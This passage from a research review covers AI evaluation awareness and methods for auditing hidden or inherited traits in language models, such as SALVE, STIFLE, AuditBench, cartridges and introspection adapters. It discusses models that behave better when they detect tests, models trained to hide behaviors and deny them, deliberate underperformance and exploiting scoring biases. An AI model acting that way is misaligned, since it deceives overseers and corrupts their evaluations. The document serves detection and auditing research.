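The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence. Heidari and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open models. In every model, the best classifier distinguished test prompts from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The classifier's score for a prompt also correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned testing (always below 0.19), though every prompt in that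 comparison was a test, which limited how much the scores could differ.

*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* proposes training a model on openly hypothetical scenarios, then using consistency training to make it behave the same way in realistic ones. Elstner, later a co-author of the rate-matching paper, replied that BCT would be a bad way to do this because the model would receive a hint that it is being tested and learn to write reasoning as if the hint were not there. Unlike a user's guess about an exam answer, which may be irrelevant, a hint about testing is true information about the model's situation. Elstner worried that the model could learn a general habit of leaving such information out of its reasoning. He suggested rewarding only the final action, as rate matching does.

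### The choice of reference

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios that look like tests and 30% of scenarios that look like ordinary use. Rate matching lowers the 30% toward 5% if the test-like scenarios are the reference, but raises the 5% toward 30% if the ordinary-looking ones are. The reward is equally high either way, because it measures only the gap between the two rates.

If the model is trained to extend its good test behavior to real use, success is hard to verify. The tests showed bad behavior 5% of the time before training and would show 5% afterward, whether or not the model had improved in real use. The researchers instead propose training the model to behave in tests as it does in ordinary-looking scenarios, when it does not think it is being tested. If that training works, the measured rate rises from 5% to 30%. The model is no safer, but developers can now see the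 problem and try to reduce it with ordinary safety training.

Either way, the training needs scenarios that the model treats as real. Elstner pointed out that a model might come to treat every training scenario as a test. It would then misbehave in 5% of both kinds of scenario, so the gap and the reward would both be zero. The model could continue to misbehave in real use, and the training would not affect that behavior.

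*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes fine-tuning models on synthetic documents about helping evaluators form an accurate picture of how a model behaves in use. This approach does not require the model to mistake a test for ordinary use. It closed 70% to 100% of the gap in five of seven settings. In the other two, it did no better than fine-tuning on documents about other subjects or adding a system prompt that asked for cooperation.

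### A copy for comparison

Imran and colleagues have not yet tested rate matching on this problem, and they advise against building it into a released model for now. The training pressure that taught the model to behave differently on tests would remain. Under both that pressure and rate matching, a model might learn to be consistent only where developers train and check for consistency, and the developers would wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem. The researchers also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can worsen existing faults. In addition, developers should not release a copy trained to misbehave on tests as often as it does in ordinary use.

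One recommendation is to keep the consistency-trained model as a separate copy and give it and the original the same tests. If the original misbehaves in 5% of cases and the copy in 30%, the original may have been responding to signs that it was being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* allows a similar comparison without retraining, by adding a vector to the model's activations that suppresses its awareness of the test.

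A difference between the copies is a reason to investigate but not proof, because the extra training may have changed other behavior as well. Agreement is even weaker evidence, because the original may behave the same everywhere, or the copy may have learned consistency only on scenarios like those in its training.

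## How inherited biases could be detected

Most tests for inherited bias also compare two copies of a model. How much this reveals depends on what else the auditor has. Correct answers are the most useful, because they expose errors that both copies share. An auditor who has the training data and can retrain the model can work out where a change came from. With only the two models, an auditor can still look for differences but may not know which ones matter.

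### With correct answers

The basic test is to give the model the same clean prompts before and after training and count its errors. An auditor can then repeat the test with misleading and helpful cues added, restore any inoculation prompt to measure the re-elicitation gap, and check how often the model's reasoning mentions a cue that changed its answer.

An average error rate can hide a change. Suppose a model gets each of two questions wrong half the time, and after training it always gets one right and the other wrong. The error rate is still 50%, but repeating a question no longer reveals that the model was unsure.

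The auditor should sample several answers to each question to separate stable errors from varying ones. Tan and colleagues count an error as self-consistent only if 15 further samples agree with it. This rule is strict, since a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would pass less than half the time (0.95¹⁵ is about 0.46). Recording each question's error rate before and after training avoids the need for a cutoff and shows which errors were amplified and which were only preserved.

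### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong before training, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 23%. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power). If each model answers its own random set of questions, each set needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.77) / (0.23 − 0.20)² ≈ 2,900

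questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The requirement falls quickly for larger changes, to about 1,100 per set for a rise from 20% to 25%. It therefore helps to decide in advance which changes matter. Africa and Mani define a training method as non-neutral if it changes a fault's rate by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 points, three of their four planted faults qualified under several methods.

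Asking both models the same questions usually requires far fewer. Some questions are hard for both models and others easy for both, and this variation cancels out in a paired comparison. Only questions on which the result changes provide evidence. If 5% change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the error rate again rises by 3 points, but the number needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02) / 0.03² ≈ 610.

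The saving depends on how closely the two models' results match. If they were unrelated, about 34% of questions would change, and the formula would again give about 2,900. A model trained on its own answers normally still agrees with its earlier version on most questions. Random sampling adds changes unrelated to training, so averaging several answers per question helps.

An auditor who tests for 20 independent kinds of error at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the level to 0.25% for each test reduces that chance to about 5% but nearly doubles the number of questions needed. The calculation also accounts only for random variation in the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs. Africa and Mani's results varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect, so testing a claim about a training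 method requires several runs.

### With the training data and the means to retrain

A developer can look for a fault in the self-targets before training on them. If the targets flatter the user more often than the student currently does, successful training would increase flattery. If the method chooses among several answers, the developer can also check whether faulty ones tend to score higher. Africa and Mani report that many of the clean answers from their sycophantic models already contained the fault, which such an audit could have shown in advance.

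A clean test result does not guarantee a safe student. The teacher in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment initially refused harmful requests, but repeated self-distillation weakened the refusals. A developer who can retrain the model can use control runs to investigate such changes. The error rates below are invented to show how to interpret these runs.

| Version of the model | Errors |
|---|---|
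| Before training | 20% |
| Trained on its own answers, with no change of prompt | 21% |
| Trained on its own answers from the teacher prompt | 26% |
| Trained on another model's answers to the same teacher prompts | 21% |

Here, further fine-tuning accounts for 1 point of the rise and the changed prompt for another 5. The rise nearly disappears when another model writes the targets, which suggests that the errors came from the original model's answers. This comparison is the hardest to interpret because another model's answers also differ in style and quality. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the targets with answers from a much stronger model, training removed less of the planted fault. A model of similar ability from another developer would make a fairer comparison, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes.

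### Finding a trait that nobody has named

These tests require the auditor to know what to count. Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method meant to describe an unknown trait using only the training data. It relies on their result that no other system prompt predicts a prompted teacher's data better than the one used to generate the data.

SALVE first learns a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that takes the place of the system prompt and makes the training data as probable as possible. The vectors aren't readable text, so SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, one sentence at a time. At each step, it tries 64 possible continuations and keeps the four that best predict the data.

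Given number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One prompt began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats." The seven methods that didn't ask the model to describe a soft prompt never named the animal. One of them returned generic instructions, three returned gibberish, and three produced more fluent text that fitted the data less well. When the researchers diluted the biased lists with other numbers, SALVE generally still named the animal if enough biased data remained to change a student.

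SALVE was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by adding a vector to its activations instead of writing a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the candidates included a description that named the animal, but SALVE selected another that fitted the data better. A short prompt may not capture every effect of a change to a model's activations or weights. The descriptions can also include made-up details. From data selected to encourage sycophancy, one model produced a prompt that promised only compliments and then said it was "very judgmental about carbs." An auditor would have to test each part of a description.

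Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks, all generated by the suspect teacher. The auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. A trait present in all the teacher's data should change the weights by about the same amount each time, while the changes from useful skills should vary from task to task.

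Averaging the changes is not enough, because the skills may be much larger. Suppose the trait moves the weights by 1 unit on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill moves them by 5 units with a standard deviation of 2.5. The average then contains five times as much of the skill as of the trait. STIFLE divides by the variance, which in this simple case gives

- trait: 1 / 0.1² = 100
- skill: 5 / 2.5² = 0.8.

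The estimated direction now reflects the trait almost entirely. The general formula for this direction is S⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the covariance matrix across datasets.

Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. When they removed the right amount, the preference disappeared and the model still did the task about as well. To find out what the direction meant, they subtracted many times that amount. The model then mentioned the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, and when asked for its least favorite animal. These answers show which animal the trait involves more clearly than whether the model likes it.

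STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait. A harmless habit that every dataset teaches, such as giving shorter answers, could look as consistent as a bias. The experiments used only one 7-billion-parameter model and did not cover traits that appear only in some contexts, such as backdoors.

### With only the two models

An auditor without the training data can run both models on the same prompts and compare the probabilities they give each token. The largest differences may not be the important ones. Suppose training raises the chance that an answer begins with "Sure" from 30% to 40%, and triples the chance that it begins with "owl" from 0.001% to 0.003%. The change in "Sure" contributes about 1,700 times as much KL divergence. A preference for owls might still show up as a small shift in the same direction on thousands of prompts, but the auditor would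 have to know to add up the changes for owls.

Another approach is to have an AI agent question the suspect model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 talks to the model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

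The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which raised this to 58.0%, uses a helper model to write many openings that the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that inspected the audited model's activations helped less.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behavior. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the behavior. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations demonstrating the behavior and had then received the stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The demonstrations came from a version of Claude with the behavior in its prompt, so this training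 resembles context distillation, except that the teacher was a different model from the student. The low success rate is therefore discouraging for audits of self-distilled models, although most of those are not specially trained to hide what they learned.

Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer. In one case, summaries described a model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those faults.

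### Making a hidden preference easier to see

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) amplified a hidden preference before the audit. They first planted one in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by on-policy context distillation. The teacher's prompt told it to always name owls as its favorite animal. The student, which didn't have this instruction, continued lists of numbers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. A second experiment used Fanta as the favorite soda.

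The student acquired the preference even though it wrote the training text itself and that text contained only numbers. This shows that traits can also transfer in on-policy training, which earlier experiments on subliminal learning had left open. The transfer did not depend on low-rank adaptation either, since the researchers trained all of the student's weights.

Training stopped after 24 steps for owls and 36 for Fanta. By then, the models often gave the planted answer when asked about favorites (50% of the time for Fanta), but mentioned it on other subjects no more often than the original model did. The detection method, published in July 2026, has three steps.

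1. The auditor freezes the original model's weights and attaches a cartridge, a small set of trainable values that the model processes as if they were earlier text. The main tests used a cartridge the length of 16 tokens.
2. Using 5,000 general instructions, the auditor trains only the cartridge, so that the original model's token probabilities match the suspect's.
3. An auditing agent questions the original model with the cartridge attached.

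The researchers audited each version 30 times with Petri, an auditing agent that they adapted to look for preferences, and 30 times with the agent from AuditBench. For comparison, they also imitated the suspect in two ways, by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and by training all of the original model's weights.

| Audits that named the preference (%) | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA | All weights |
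|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37 | 70 | 10 | 17 |
| Owls, AuditBench agent | 13 | 30 | 6 | 11 |
| Fanta, Petri | 33 | 100 | 47 | 47 |
| Fanta, AuditBench agent | 17 | 67 | 20 | 40 |

The cartridge did best in every row. The rise from 13% to 30% is a change from four audits to nine, which could be chance, but the other three improvements are harder to attribute to chance.

The larger adapters also learned the preference, and on direct questions the Fanta versions expressed it more often than the suspect did. But they had enough capacity to copy the rest of the suspect's behavior, including not mentioning Fanta when the subject was something else.

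### Why a smaller adapter can reveal more

Talaei and colleagues divide the difference between the two models into a bias, which pushes in the same direction on many prompts, and many smaller changes that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose that on unrelated prompts the bias raises the log-probability of "Fanta" by 1.0, while the other changes lower it by 0.8 in total. The net rise in the suspect is then only 0.2, and a perfect copy would have the same rise. A small adapter that learns the whole bias but only a quarter of the other changes would have a rise of 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, four times as large.

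The theory therefore predicts that an intermediate adapter size works best, because an adapter that is too small can't represent the bias and one that is too large also learns the changes that conceal it. Cartridge lengths from 4 to 64 tokens followed this pattern, with the best result at 16.

Other evidence supports only part of the explanation. When the researchers split the difference between the models into components, the eight largest contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total variation. This shows that the bias is concentrated in a few components, but not that leaving out the rest magnifies it, since keeping 86% of a signal makes it slightly weaker. Small size alone isn't sufficient either, since Petri's success with LoRA on the Fanta model stayed between 33% and 47% at every rank from 1 to 256.

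The kind of adapter probably matters as much as its size. A prompt affects a language model through stored values that the model uses when processing later tokens, and a cartridge consists of such values. If a deleted system prompt introduced the bias, a cartridge can recreate much of that prompt's effect, whereas LoRA has to produce it indirectly by changing the weights.

This match may limit the method to biases that began as prompts, though it works fairly broadly among those. When the planted prompts described an owl or Fanta without naming it, the cartridge raised Petri's success to 100% for both preferences. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, success rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. An owl preference also survived further training in mathematics, and Petri still found it in 28 of 30 audits with the cartridge. Talaei and colleagues expect the method to have more trouble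 with biases from poisoned data, backdoors or direct edits to the weights, which may not have the same simple structure.

The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the original model and access to both models' token probabilities, which companies that offer a model only through an online service often don't provide. The tests used models with 3 and 4 billion weights and two harmless preferences. The researchers leave political framing and demographic stereotypes to future work, and these biases could be spread over many more components.

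The agents also had some help. Petri was told that the model had a hidden preference. According to the paper, neither agent was told of any category close to the target, but one of Petri's five published instructions lists animals, drinks and brands among the subjects to try. An auditor with no reason to suspect a preference would probably do worse.

The open-ended audits also produced false alarms. In about a quarter of them, the agent reported a bias in favor of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. If each audit independently has a 25% chance of producing this report, at least one of 30 audits almost certainly will. The researchers therefore counted how often separate audits identified the planted preference. They don't report trying the cartridge on a fine-tuned model without a planted bias, which would show how often the method makes a harmless quirk look like a fault.

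### Training a model to report what it learned

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own hidden behaviors. They started with hundreds of copies of a base model and gave each a known behavior, such as downplaying fire risks. They trained most of the copies by context distillation, with the behavior described in the teacher's system prompt.

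They then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base. Preparing the adapter takes a lot of work, but using it on another model takes little.

With this adapter as a tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same evaluation. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves report 58% for their best tool, so the advantage may be small. The adapter also worked on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a system that scores its answers. The model admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated that its overall aim was a high score.

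The main weakness is again false reports. With the adapter, 33.0% of responses from models that deliberately underperform on tests described this behavior, but so did 15.8% of responses from models with other faults. On the base model, many of the reported behaviors came from the adapter's training examples. The adapter's reports therefore need checking before they can be treated as findings.

### Errors the original model already had

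Comparing a self-trained model with the original can reveal errors that training added or made more frequent, but not errors it preserved, which are the ones a self-target is most likely to carry over. Suppose a model gives the same wrong year for a treaty, with the same probability, before and after self-training. The two models' outputs do not differ on that question, so a cartridge has no difference to learn, and the weight changes may contain no trace of the error.

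If training makes the model give its own wrong year where it used to accept a user's correction, the comparison will show a difference. But without the right answer, this change looks the same as the model successfully resisting a misleading suggestion.

Asking the model about itself helps only a little. Shenoy and colleagues tested their method on two hidden behaviors that were already in the base model when they trained the adapter. The models reported these behaviors in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviors were added later. Without an adapter, neither model reported its behavior. But the researchers had planted distinctive habits, and a model that is wrong about the date has no unusual habit to report.

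An agent that questions only the trained model can also find faults that were there from the start, if it recognizes them. Flattery is easier to recognize in a conversation than a false date, which looks like any other date. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their agents may report real problems that came with Llama, which complicates the scoring because only finding the planted behavior counts as a success.

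Evidence about such errors has to come from outside the model and its copies. A second model can conveniently provide it, since models from different developers often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong, and tested them on stable errors. On science questions, a classifier using Qwen2.5-7B's own activations scored 0.825, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using Llama-3.1-70B's activations on the same answers scored 0.874, and combining the two gave 0.879. Replacing the 70B model with a Llama model of only 3 billion weights still gave a combined score of 0.845.

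The researchers needed correct answers to train these classifiers, and a second model can't supply them when both models have learned the same popular misconception. To find those errors, an auditor needs reference works, experts, measurements or programs that check the result. Checking a random sample of 1,000 clean answers is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points if the rate is near 20%, but finding a rare error on a particular subject requires questions about that subject.
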